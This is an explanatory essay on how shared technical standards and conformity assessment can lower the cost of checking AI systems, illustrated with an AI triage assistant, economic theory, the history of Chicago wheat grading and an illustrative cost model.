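# How shared technical standards lower the cost of verifying AI systems, and where they fail to

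## What checking an AI system costs and what a technical standard is

A technical standard is a published document, meant for repeated use, that fixes terms, requirements, test methods or procedures. Standards have long covered things like shipping containers and Wi-Fi connections, and standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence too. Checking whether an AI system is safe, secure or fair takes money, expertise and access to the system. When buyers, insurers and regulators each check in their own way, each bears the full cost. A shared standard can lower that cost by settling in advance what to check, how to test it and how to report the result. The savings depend on the property being checked, because some properties of AI systems are much harder to write into a document than others.

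Suppose a hospital wants to offer its patients an AI triage assistant, a program that reads a description of symptoms and recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to the emergency department. The hospital, its malpractice insurer and the regulator responsible for medical software all want to know whether the assistant is safe. Without a standard that all three accept, each commissions its own check, with separate criteria, methods and contracts. The vendor has to answer three sets of questions about the same software, and the next hospital that considers using it has to start over.

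The cost of checking an AI system is uncertain but large. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), Glenn Cohen, who teaches health law at Harvard, said people in large hospital systems had told him that properly vetting one complex algorithm and the way a hospital uses it costs $300,000 to $500,000. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, an article on children's imaging, cites one deployment at $425,000 per tool over five years, but that figure includes labour and annual service, and the article reports that no known published analysis covers the cost of every step. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) summarised US survey data from 2023 in which 65% of nonfederal hospitals used predictive models, often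 without having assessed them on their own patients' data.

### The five parts of the cost

Each of these checks has five costs: deciding what to check, obtaining access, testing, interpreting the result, and settling disputes or enforcing. A published test of a triage tool illustrates them. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the health feature that OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026.

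Because "safe" is too broad to test directly, the team tested whether the program recommends the same urgency of care as physicians would. An insurer testing for safety might instead have chosen the errors that lead to lawsuits. The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 medical fields, each in one version with laboratory values and vital signs and one without. Three physicians then set the correct answer for each on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, using 85 guideline citations from 58 professional bodies.

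This team could easily get access to ChatGPT Health because it was open to the public. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to check the team's finding in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They were working in Sydney, where OpenAI did not offer the product, so they had to use six general-purpose models instead. A hospital that wants to know how an assistant would do on its own patients also needs records of past cases, which an insurer does not have. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the decisions that 25 emergency physicians at a hospital in Thessaloniki had made on 39,375 cases, and the best models matched the physicians in 61.7% of them.

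Running the tests adds to the work. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran every vignette in 16 variations of the patient's race, sex, barriers to care and reassurance from family or friends, which gave 960 responses. They also warned that an update may change the model's behaviour, so the tests may need to be repeated. Testing can also take a lot of computing time. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* described a comparison of six hospital early-warning systems that kept a supercomputer busy for several days and found huge differences between the products. A past president of the American Medical Association told the same outlet that he could not point to any standard for evaluating such algorithms.

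The headline figure was that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 51.6%. All 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the program made no such error in 128 responses. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four vignettes to their six models, the error rate depended on the form of the question. It was 17% with the original prompt, which demanded a letter from A to D, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered that message with a letter. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the models did better in free text. Three models chose the right letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts but gave the right advice in all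 25 when they could write freely. The Sydney group never tested ChatGPT Health, so its results don't disprove the 51.6% figure, but they do show that a hospital manager needs to know a good deal about the test to make use of it.

Comparing across studies doesn't help much either. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that agreement between language models and human raters in earlier triage studies ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used another set of cases, found insufficiently urgent advice in 8% to 22% of high-risk responses, depending on the model. A reader can't tell how much of that spread comes from the models and how much from the tests.

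That leaves disputes. The Sydney group asked a physician to re-examine 15 difficult answers. The physician agreed with at least one of two automated graders every time about what the model had literally recommended, but the physician's own view of what the patient should have done fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about medicine, and no one is responsible for settling it. This kind of dispute is costly for the hospital in the example, because the vendor may deny that the assistant failed, the insurer may contest a claim, and a regulator that orders the product off the market needs evidence that will hold up in court.

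Economists call costs like these transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding, measuring, agreeing, monitoring and enforcing an exchange rather than producing what is exchanged. Finding out whether to trust the assistant is a transaction cost, while training it is a production cost. Institutional economics explains why agreed rules lower transaction costs, but rules will not eliminate them. Cohen points out that an assistant's performance depends partly on the staff, resources and training of the hospital that uses it, and somebody has to check that part on site. He objects that hospitals repeatedly evaluate the rest, which is common to all of them, without sharing what they learn.

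### Who checks, and who relies on the check

Verification means using evidence others can rely on to establish whether a claim about an AI system or its developer is true. A relying party is anyone who acts on the result of a check that someone else carried out. The hospital becomes one when it accepts a laboratory's report instead of running its own test.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), uses "verification" slightly more narrowly. It applies the word to claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and uses "validation" for claims about an intended future use. In these terms, a buyer would verify the claim that "the assistant sent 95 of 100 test emergencies to hospital" and validate the claim that "the assistant will be safe in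 our clinic next winter." A buyer normally wants both, and verification in the broad sense includes both.

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. An assessor can only start once someone has written down what to check. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also sorts assessments by who makes them. A vendor's test of its own assistant is a first-party assessment, even if it is done by a consultant the vendor hires and controls. A check by the hospital, which has a user's interest in the product, is a second-party assessment. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the product.

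Those who rely on a third party to check a system need a way to tell whether that party is competent. Industry has settled on accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises the competence of a laboratory, auditor or certifier. The body's authority may come from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market. In American health care, the Biden administration wanted private "assurance labs" to vet algorithms under agreed standards so that hospitals could rely on the results. According to Cohen, the Trump administration agrees that there is a problem but has signalled that it dislikes this solution.

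### Kinds of technical standard

Standards differ in what they fix, and therefore in which of the five costs they can lower.

| Kind | What it fixes | Example | Costs it can lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminology | The meaning of words | ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary of conformity assessment | Deciding what to check; settling disputes |
| Test method | How to make a measurement | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on the performance of classifiers; IEEE 3129, on the robustness of image recognition | Testing; interpreting |
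| Performance or outcome | The result a system must reach | A ceiling on missed emergencies (hypothetical) | Deciding what to check; interpreting; settling disputes |
| Process or management system | How an organisation must work | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Deciding what to check; access to records; enforcing |
| Reporting format | What a report must contain | TRIPOD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models | Access to information; interpreting |

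A single document may combine several kinds of standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes European standards as covering requirements, test methods and documentation together, so that others can audit and reproduce the work. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) puts requirements and test methods in separate layers. The distinction is useful because either is of little use without the other. Suppose a performance standard allowed a triage assistant to under-rate at most 20% of emergencies. On the four vignettes that Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran, the six models taken together would pass with the original prompt (17%), narrowly fail with patient-style messages and a forced letter (21%), and fail badly in free text (50%). The result depends on the test method, so the 20% ceiling is meaningless unless a method is specified too. If only the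 test method is specified, each hospital has to decide for itself how many missed emergencies are too many.

Standards help least with access. An auditor can learn from a process standard which records a well-run developer ought to have, and a reporting format can give everyone some facts at once, but it takes a contract or a law to oblige a vendor to open its system to an outsider. Process standards also tend to be general. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) surveys the main ones for AI, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and finds that they are deliberately high-level and leave open, for instance, what evidence a company must keep so that someone can replay a disputed action. An auditor would want that evidence after an accident.

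### Outcomes or procedures

Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, describes a trade-off between standards that fix the outcome and standards that fix the procedure. An outcome-based standard sets a target and leaves the method to the company. This allows for invention and local circumstances, but the result may be hard to audit and open to gaming, and some companies will not know where to begin. A process-based standard prescribes steps, such as documenting where data came from or carrying out an impact assessment. An auditor can confirm fairly easily that a company took these steps, but the company may take them without improving anything else.

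In the triage example, a process standard might require the vendor to review every missed emergency within a week. An auditor could confirm this from the vendor's files even if the assistant still missed half of all asthma attacks. The 20% ceiling addresses what patients care about, but it leads to all the arguments over vignettes and answer formats.

Many standards mix the process-based and outcome-based approaches. Schiff's example of a process-based document is the NIST framework. He classes ISO/IEC reports on testing robustness and assessing bias as outcome-based, but adds that they often don't set numerical thresholds. That seems to me the most important detail for anyone hoping to reduce the work of interpretation, because without a threshold each relying party still has to decide alone what score is good enough.

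### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers use the word "standard" in nearly the opposite sense. In legal writing, a rule specifies in advance what is required ("no faster than 50 kilometres an hour"), while a standard leaves that to whoever judges the case afterwards ("drive with reasonable care"). By that usage most technical standards are rules, and Schiff describes modern standards as "codified rules". The exceptions are mostly process standards. A clause that requires adequate risk management without defining "adequate" is a standard in the lawyer's sense, so the auditor still has to decide what is adequate.

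### The early case for AI standards

The general case for standards as a tool of AI governance goes back to *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon argued that governments and AI researchers might not need new institutions to influence how AI developed, because international standards bodies already knew how to build agreement among experts. Trade treaties, procurement rules and customers already spread the resulting standards around the world. He also thought standards could be useful between rivals, because a laboratory that publicly commits to one gives outsiders partial information about its practices without disclosing everything it does. He noted that the leading AI research organisations worried about risk were conspicuously absent from standards work at the time. AI standards have since multiplied, and Schiff's chapter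 draws on an analysis of more than 500 of them.

Cihon classified standards by the incentives of those who adopt them. Companies follow what he called network standards, such as the Wi-Fi protocol, without policing because each gains by doing what the others do. Enforced standards impose a cost on a company for the benefit of other people, so they need audits, penalties or some reward. His main example was ISO 14001, on environmental management. Certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, yet there were more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017 because companies wanted the reputation that came with it. Cihon noted that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

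He also cautioned that the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction, the harder it is to get a standard adopted without outside pressure. He thought an enforced standard for safety in basic AI research was unlikely to emerge unless the AI community made a concerted effort. A hospital can refuse to buy a triage assistant that lacks a certificate, but researchers experimenting on an unreleased model have no customer who could insist on one.

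## Why shared rules and conventions make checking cheaper

A hospital that will only buy a triage assistant with a certificate is trying to avoid having to test the assistant. Much of the economics behind that choice comes from older work on ordinary goods such as oranges, used cars and wheat, whose buyers also struggle to find out what they are getting.

### Measuring the same orange twice

*Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) considers a shopper who buys oranges for their juice. Weighing an orange is easy, but the skin hides the pulp, so judging the juice takes effort and the shopper may still get it wrong. Barzel assumed that each grocer sorts oranges into bins, posts one price per bin and lets customers choose. If the oranges in a bin differ enough, customers will pick through them. A customer who wants only oranges from the best quarter has to inspect four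 for every one she buys, and the next customer handles the three rejects again.

If the grocer does the sorting, one inspection per orange is enough. Barzel therefore expected competition to lead sellers to do it. A grocer who sorts just finely enough that customers stop inspecting the oranges themselves can offer the lowest total cost, counting both the price and the customer's time. This holds however expensive measuring is, as long as it costs the grocer no more than it costs the customers. Customers' own inspections only determine who gets the better oranges, without producing any extra juice.

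Barzel's argument weakens when a good has many attributes, because buyers will sort again by whichever ones the seller ignored. Maloney (2004), in teaching notes on the article, argues that repeated sorting is wasteful if all buyers care about the same attributes, but efficient if each cares about different ones. The hospital, the insurer and the regulator all care whether the triage assistant recognises an asthma attack, so they could share one good test of that. Only the hospital cares whether the assistant suits its own night shift, so it should check that itself. A second test of a shared attribute can still be worthwhile when it exposes a weakness in the first, as the Sydney group's rerun of the triage study did.

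The buyer also has to trust whoever did the measuring. Someone buying a six-pack of beer touches one or two bottles to see whether they are cold, so the shop can save money by cooling only the bottles within easy reach. Barzel discussed warranties and brand names as solutions. A warranty lets the buyer check quality while using the product, when defects are easy to find, and a brand name gives the seller a reputation to protect.

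Barzel saw technical standards as a substitute for brands. If canners could easily measure the sweetness and tenderness of peas, they could print the figures on the label, and shoppers would need a familiar name less. He predicted that brands would matter most for goods with few attributes that anyone can measure in a standard way, but he supported this with casual observations rather than tests. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) reports a 1995 survey that asked about 1,000 British adults how they reassured themselves that household products were safe. The producer's name was the most common answer, at 30%, while 24% mentioned the Kitemark, a British certification mark, and 18% mentioned conformity with a British Standard. People could give several answers, so the survey shows that shoppers used both brands and standards, but not that one replaced the other. If Barzel is right,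 a standard for triage assistants would help an unknown vendor more than a famous one.

### When buyers cannot check at all

Barzel's shopper can squeeze an orange before buying it, but in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof asked what happens when buyers can learn nothing about the individual item. He imagined used cars whose quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer.

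If the going price is *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls too. As a result, no one sells a car at any price, even though every sale would have left both sides better off.

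Even a crude certificate can restore trade in half of this market. Suppose a reliable tester certifies every car with a quality of at least 1. At a price of 2, all the owners of certified cars are willing to sell. The average quality of these cars is 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so the better half of the cars sell even though buyers still can't tell a 1.1 from a 1.9. The owners of uncertified cars still can't sell theirs.

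The certificate loses its value quickly if the tester makes mistakes. If the tester wrongly passes more than a fifth of the cars that should fail, buyers will no longer pay 2, and the owners of the best cars withdraw. If the tester wrongly passes more than a quarter, no price suits both buyers and sellers, and the market disappears again. The exact fractions depend on Akerlof's assumed numbers, but they illustrate why so much effort goes into establishing that testers are competent.

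Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that counteract the problem. Swann cites Leland's later work showing that stringent standards can help overcome it. Swann adds that cheaper measurement addresses its cause, since a buyer who can measure a product no longer knows less about it than the seller does. A vendor that spends heavily to make its triage assistant better at catching emergencies is like the owner of a good car. Unless hospitals can tell that the assistant is better, the vendor can't charge more for it and may stop spending.

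### Rules, and someone to enforce them

A tester's certificate is of little use if the seller can ignore it. Douglass North's *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) is mainly about the background rules that govern such exchanges. By institutions he meant the rules of the game, both written law and unwritten norms, while organisations such as companies are the players. He divided the cost of exchange into the cost of measuring the valuable attributes of what people trade and the cost of protecting rights and enforcing agreements. A society's rules help determine both costs. Candela quotes a similar remark from Barzel's later work, that changes in institutions may lower the cost of transacting, although in the standard economic model they cannot lower the cost of production.

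Enforcement matters because the two sides of a deal rarely do their part at the same time. *Transaction Management* (den Butter, 2010) treats this delay between agreement and delivery as the fundamental problem of exchange. Its example, taken from the economic historian Avner Greif, is the Maghribi traders, medieval Jewish merchants who worked over such long distances that they could check on one another only much later. Family ties and social networks kept them to their promises, and legal systems eventually took over that role. North described a similar shift from personal dealings towards trade between strangers, which depends on a third party to enforce agreements. He also warned that people with bargaining power often make rules to suit themselves, so a rule can persist without being efficient.

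Den Butter puts transaction costs at up to half of all value added in small, open, service-based economies such as the Netherlands. But he defines these costs broadly, including recruitment and departmental meetings as well as buying and selling.

If a hospital's contract says an AI system may miss at most 20% of emergencies, that limit is easier to enforce when the contract also names a published test method. Otherwise, the vendor can answer any bad result with a better one from a different test, and a judge has to decide which side's expert is right.

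Oliver Williamson argued in *The Governance of Contractual Relations* that people economise by matching the arrangement to the transaction. The choice depends on how uncertain the transaction is, how often it recurs, and how much the parties must invest in things that have little value outside the deal. He called this last attribute asset specificity. It matters because a party that has made such an investment can't easily walk away, and the other party may take advantage.

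Ordinary market buying works well for standard goods, since either side can go elsewhere. For deals that are both specialised and frequent, a long partnership or a merger may be worthwhile. Williamson thought that specialised but occasional deals suited an outside expert who could settle disputes, such as the architect in a building contract, because the parties deal too rarely to justify setting up their own system for doing so. Buying a triage assistant resembles this last case, because a hospital does it only every few years and much of the preparation is useless for anything else. An independent laboratory is therefore a natural candidate for the architect's role.

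Standards reduce how much is specific to each deal. Den Butter points out that traders who share a uniform standard spend less time specifying what they want. He contrasts this with cases where a buyer's demands are so unusual that the parties develop a standard just for their relationship, which ties them more closely together.

Den Butter, Groot and Lazrak (2007), in *The Transaction Costs Perspective on Standards as a Source of Trade*, argued that well-designed standards can considerably reduce transaction costs and so increase trade, with the shipping container as their main example. By contrast, Swann describes research on exporters who must move their goods between pallets of different sizes because countries have different standards, and must therefore keep several sizes in stock. This is a particular burden for exporters in the poorest countries, whose goods are worth little per tonne.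 A software vendor does similar work when it rewrites the same safety evidence for each hospital's questionnaire.

### Why people keep to a shared method

People follow some shared rules even when no court or inspector enforces them. The philosopher David Lewis explained how this works in *Convention* (1969). When a telephone call is cut off, both people want to talk again, but they fail if both call back or both wait. It doesn't matter much who calls, as long as each correctly expects what the other will do. In Lewis's account, a pattern of behavior is a convention when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if people had expected that instead.

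Two evaluators choosing a test method face a similar problem. Suppose the hospital prefers to test triage assistants with multiple-choice questions, with options from A to D, because scoring is quick. The insurer prefers free-text answers, because patients read sentences. Each evaluator gains 2 points from using its preferred method and 1 point from using the other. Each gains another 2 points if both use the same method, because they can pool their results. In the table, the hospital's payoff comes first.

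| | Insurer uses letters | Insurer uses free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital uses letters | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Hospital uses free text | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Either shared method is stable because each side would do worse by switching alone. If both use letters, the hospital would fall from 4 to 1 by switching, and the insurer from 3 to 2. If both use free text, the hospital would fall from 3 to 2, and the insurer from 4 to 1. Both also prefer either shared method to working separately.

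They may still work separately. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the other will use letters. The hospital expects 3 points from letters and 2 from free text, so it chooses letters. The insurer expects 2 points from letters and 3 from free text, so it chooses free text, and they end up with 2 points each. If *q* is the insurer's estimate of the probability that the hospital will use letters, the insurer expects 1 + 2*q* from letters and 4 − 2*q* from free text, so it will choose letters only if *q* is above three quarters. The hospital, which prefers letters, will choose them if it thinks the chance that the insurer will use them is above one quarter.

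A published standard can change the outcome without changing any number in the table. If the insurer reads that hospitals have agreed to use letters, and believes it, *q* rises above three quarters and the insurer does best by using letters too. Lewis said that such expectations could come from explicit agreement, from precedent, or from one option standing out. A standards committee supplies the agreement at first, and after a few years the expectation comes mostly from precedent.

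This reasoning applies equally to better and worse methods. The Sydney group found that changing the answer format can greatly change a model's error rate, so the choice of convention affects how safe an assistant appears. Evaluators might settle on the less informative method and keep using it because none of them gains by switching alone. Economists call this lock-in.

The table also omits the vendor, which doesn't share the evaluators' interest in comparable results and will usually want whichever method produces the better score. Cihon's distinction between network standards and enforced standards applies here. Evaluators may follow a common method voluntarily, but they can't count on the vendor to do so without a contract, an audit or a law.

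### The work of making things comparable

The evaluators in the table choose between two finished methods, which somebody had to build first. The French economist and sociologist Laurent Thévenot called this work an "investment in forms" in *Rules and Implements* (1984). By a form he meant something that lets people treat different things as equivalent, such as a classification, a unit of measurement, a job description or a technical standard. Creating one takes money and effort at the start, as buying a machine does. The return comes later, when people can coordinate without working out the equivalence again. The size of the return depends on how long the form lasts, how widely people accept it, and how firmly they have built it into documents and equipment.

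The triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues required a small amount of upfront work of this kind. An asthma attack and a complication of diabetes have little in common medically, so the team needed a shared scale of urgency, and physicians to place each case on it, before anyone could count errors across both. Any evaluator who accepts that scale can now compare a new assistant's answers to the physicians' ratings with little extra work.

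The investment also involves a loss, because people who treat two things as equivalent have agreed to ignore some of their differences. Swann's example is shoe sizes. A limited range makes buying easier for most people, but people with unusual feet can no longer find a pair on the shelf and have to go to more trouble to get one. A children's hospital might have similar difficulty with a triage standard written for adults.

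Thévenot's work helped establish a French school called the economics of conventions, which disagrees with transaction-cost economics about what quality is. In Barzel's example, everyone agrees that a good orange has plenty of juice, and the only problem is the cost of measuring it. The French school doesn't take such agreement for granted. According to Diaz-Bone (2011), it holds that several conventions operate in the same situation, each a possible way of coordinating and of judging worth. Diaz-Bone (2015) describes the school as treating this plurality as part of how real situations are structured. *Convening the Company of Historians to go into Conventions, Powers, Critiques and Engagements* (Thévenot, 2012) also makes how people value forms of coordination a central subject.

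Two buyers can read the same laboratory report on a raw-milk cheese made by an old local method and still disagree about the cheese. A buyer who values tradition may think it excellent, while one who values consistent industrial hygiene may reject it. Cheaper tests won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the measurements should count for.

The Sydney group had a similar problem. The disagreement that remained after its physician's review was mostly about the right medical advice, not about what the models had recommended. A crowded emergency department may worry about patients the assistant sends in unnecessarily, while a malpractice insurer worries about those it wrongly keeps at home. A standard can settle this dispute in practice by choosing a balance between the two errors. Whoever loses the argument still has to live with the result, and a calculation of the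 time saved on measurement doesn't include that burden.

### How Chicago came to trade wheat by grade

For much of the early nineteenth century, farmers in the American Midwest sent their wheat to market in sacks, a trade William Cronon describes in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), his history of Chicago and the surrounding region. Each shipper's sacks stayed together on the journey, and the shipper generally owned them until the final sale. Buyers inspected the wheat or a sample of it before agreeing a price, so every lot had to be inspected and negotiated separately.

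Railways and steam-powered grain elevators made this system inconvenient. An elevator lifted loose grain into tall bins and poured it into ships, which was much faster than carrying sacks. It worked best when the operator could mix wheat from many owners in one bin. Owners had no reason to allow that without some assurance that they would get back wheat of the same quality.

The Chicago Board of Trade, a merchants' association founded in 1848, began to provide this assurance in 1856 by dividing wheat into white winter, red winter and spring wheat and setting a standard for each. An owner who delivered wheat to a grain elevator got a receipt for a quantity of wheat in its category, and the operator could honour the receipt with any wheat in that category.

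These first categories were too broad. A farmer who cleaned and dried his spring wheat received the same price as a neighbour who didn't, so farmers had little reason to bother. Dirty and damp wheat went into the bins with the rest, and Chicago wheat began to sell for less than Milwaukee's in New York. Much as in Akerlof's car market, buyers could see only the average quality and set their price by it.

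The Board responded by creating finer grades that accounted for condition and appointing inspectors to apply them. In 1859, Illinois granted it a charter to impose its inspection rules on members and arbitrate their disputes.

Under this system, a merchant in New York could buy No. 2 spring wheat by telegraph without seeing it or knowing the seller. He could then sell the elevator receipt to someone else, who didn't need to see the wheat either. Traders could also contract for grain months before it arrived, since the grade described what the seller had to deliver. One inspection at the elevator served every later owner, the same saving Barzel's grocer makes by sorting the oranges.

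The grades also created new ways to profit. A grade covers a range of quality, but the price jumps at its boundary. Suppose, with invented figures, that No. 1 wheat must weigh at least 58 pounds a bushel. An elevator operator has one bushel that weighs 60 pounds and another that weighs 56, which is only good enough for No. 2. If the operator mixes them, they average 58 pounds and both can be sold as No. 1, so the second bushel fetches a higher price even though the wheat is no better than before.

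Farmers resented this kind of mixing. They suspected that elevators bought their wheat at too low a grade and sold it at a higher one, but they had little means of proving it at the elevator. Some operators also issued receipts for grain they didn't have. Illinois's new constitution of 1870 put the elevators under public regulation, and an 1871 law moved grain inspection from the Board to the state.

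Trading by grade also made it easier to corner the market. A speculator could buy contracts for more No. 2 wheat than the city held, along with much of the wheat itself. When delivery fell due, the sellers might have to buy wheat of that grade from the speculator at whatever price he named. Craig Pirrong examined the successes and failures of such exchanges in *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions* (1995). An exchange has a strong reason to adopt rules that save its members money, but less reason to stop a practice that enriches some members at the expense of outsiders.

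In markets for futures, which are standard contracts for later delivery, the exchange certifies that goods meet the written specification, so the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller. But Barzel noticed that the seller gains nothing from any quality the specification leaves out. He thought this explained why traders described farm goods on these markets as low-quality or "garbage" grade even when they met every stated requirement. He cited a 1926 study by Carl Alsberg of wheat, whose protein was costly to measure. High-protein wheat went to regular customers, and low-protein wheat went into the impersonal market.

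A grade still has some value despite this. Barzel also imagined growers who use a chemical to redden their apples because shoppers treat colour as a sign of taste. The chemical makes colour a less reliable guide, but each further dose adds less colour, so growers stop when another dose would cost more than it earns. The redder apples are still somewhat tastier on average, and shoppers go on using colour because tasting every apple would cost even more. The argument depends on those diminishing returns, because if growers could keep reddening apples at no greater cost, colour would eventually stop indicating taste.

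A limit of 20% on missed emergencies would create a boundary like the one between No. 1 and No. 2 wheat. A vendor whose assistant misses 21% would gain a lot from a small improvement. The certificate would give a vendor at 12% no reason to improve further, and it would give neither vendor a reason to improve qualities the test doesn't cover.

### Who pays for a standard and who writes it

The Chicago merchants paid for their grading system because they expected to profit from it. Often the benefits of a standard are spread too widely for any one group to expect that. Charles Kindleberger discussed this problem in *Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods* (1983, reprinted in Edward Elgar's *The Economics of Standards*). Many people can use a public good at once without using it up, and excluding anyone from it is hard or undesirable. If one hospital tests an assistant with a published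 method, every other hospital can still use that method.

Each user of a standard may wait for somebody else to pay for developing it. Suppose a test method costs $1 million to develop and would save $50,000 for each of 100 hospitals. Together they would save $5 million, but no single hospital has a reason to spend the $1 million, so nobody develops the method unless they share the cost. Kindleberger's title points to a middle possibility, in which a group such as a trade association provides a standard as a collective good for its members.

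*Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999) likewise treats standards as technical infrastructure with a large public-good element. Charging for copies helps pay for the work but keeps some users out. Swann recognises that free standards would spread more widely, but warns that giving them away would undermine funding for new ones. He suggests charging different users different prices as a partial answer.

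Companies that do pay for standards may expect something in return. Swann describes how established firms can push for an unnecessarily high quality requirement. This raises their own costs, but they still gain if it raises new competitors' costs more. He sees a similar danger in health, safety and environmental standards, especially in food and agricultural trade. The same standard can make checking cheaper for buyers and leave them with fewer sellers to choose from.

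Swann also points out that an open standard helps newcomers by making public some of the knowledge that established firms would otherwise keep to themselves. Whether a standard favours established firms or newcomers therefore depends on what it requires and who helped decide those requirements.

Governments can pay for a standard, write it themselves or make sure other interests take part. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, argue that the right mix of public and private control depends on the interests and abilities of each side, and on whether the problem is national, regional or global. Swann found a strong economic case for government efforts to involve a wider range of people in standards work. For triage assistants, that would mean paying for some hospitals and patients' groups to attend committee meetings, because a small hospital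 usually can't spare a doctor, while a large vendor can afford to send an engineer to every meeting.

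## When a standard saves more than it costs

Even a committee that represents every interest can write a standard that costs more than it saves. A small cost model shows when this happens. The formula and dollar amounts are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Let *m* developers each offer one system, and let each of *n* relying parties check every system. A separate check costs *b*, including the time the developer spends answering questions, so the total is *m·n·b*. With a shared standard, someone spends *F* to write it, and testing each developer's system against it costs *t*. Each relying party then spends *r* reading each certificate. The total becomes:

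*F + m·t + m·n·r*

If 40 relying parties each check 10 developers separately at $50,000 per check, the 400 checks cost $20 million. If a standard costs $3 million to write, $300,000 per developer to test against and $2,000 each time a relying party reads a certificate, the total is $3 million + $3 million + $0.8 million, or $6.8 million. Testing each developer once for everybody therefore saves $13.2 million, much as Barzel's grocer saves his customers time by sorting the oranges.

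With 2 developers and 3 relying parties, six separate checks cost only $300,000, while the standard costs about $3.6 million.

| Developers | Relying parties | Separate checks | Shared standard | Effect of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | $0.3 million | $3.6 million | Loses $3.3 million |
| 100 | 6 | $30 million | $34.2 million | Loses $4.2 million |
| 10 | 13 | $6.5 million | $6.3 million | Saves $0.2 million |
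| 10 | 40 | $20 million | $6.8 million | Saves $13.2 million |

The standard loses money in the market with 100 developers and 6 relying parties, even though that market involves 600 checks, more than any other in the table. Reading a certificate costs $48,000 less than making a separate check, so six relying parties save $288,000 on each developer, but the test costs $300,000. Each additional developer adds to the loss, which would remain even if somebody wrote the standard for free. The test therefore saves more than it costs only if at least seven relying parties accept the developer's certificate.

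Assuming that every hospital checks every triage assistant also overstates the standard's savings. A hospital may look closely at only three of the ten available. Forty hospitals would then make 120 checks at a cost of $6 million, while the standard would cost $6.24 million.

But a separate check may cost more than $50,000. At $300,000 each, the bottom of Cohen's range, the 400 checks would cost $120 million, and the standard would look cheap by comparison. The $300,000, however, includes vetting the hospital's own use of the algorithm, which a certificate wouldn't replace.

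### What the standard leaves out

Let *k* be the share of each separate check that the standard replaces. Relying parties still do the rest, which adds *m·n·(1 − k)·b* to the cost of the standard. In the market with 10 developers and 40 relying parties, a standard that replaces half of each check brings the total to $16.8 million, which still saves money, but only $3.2 million.

The standard breaks even when *k* is 34%. Writing, testing and reading cost $6.8 million in total, or $17,000 for each of the 400 pairs of developer and relying party, and $17,000 is 34% of $50,000. Below that share, it is cheaper for the relying parties to keep checking separately. Coverage that low is quite possible, since some properties of AI systems are hard to standardize.

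So far the relying parties have done the rest of the check, but they may be tempted to skip it because a certificate appears to cover the whole check. If they all skip it, they spend $6.8 million no matter how little the standard covers, and their accounts show a saving of $13.2 million.

Some faults that the skipped verification would have caught now go undetected. If each costs $5 million in injuries, lawsuits and repairs, three across the 400 pairs are enough to exceed the total saving. The saving per pair is $33,000, or 0.66% of $5 million, so skipping the verification loses money overall if it raises the chance of an undetected fault in each pair by more than 0.66 percentage points.

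A hospital would have trouble noticing an increase that small. With ten systems to check, it would expect one extra fault in about 15 rounds of checking. It also may not pay the whole cost of a fault, which is $5 million. If the standard covers half the check, the hospital must spend $25,000 to do the rest. That spending saves money overall if it prevents at least one fault in 200 pairs. But if the hospital pays only $1 million per fault, and patients and insurers pay the other $4 million, the hospital saves money by skipping the rest of the check unless it would prevent at least one fault in 40 pairs.

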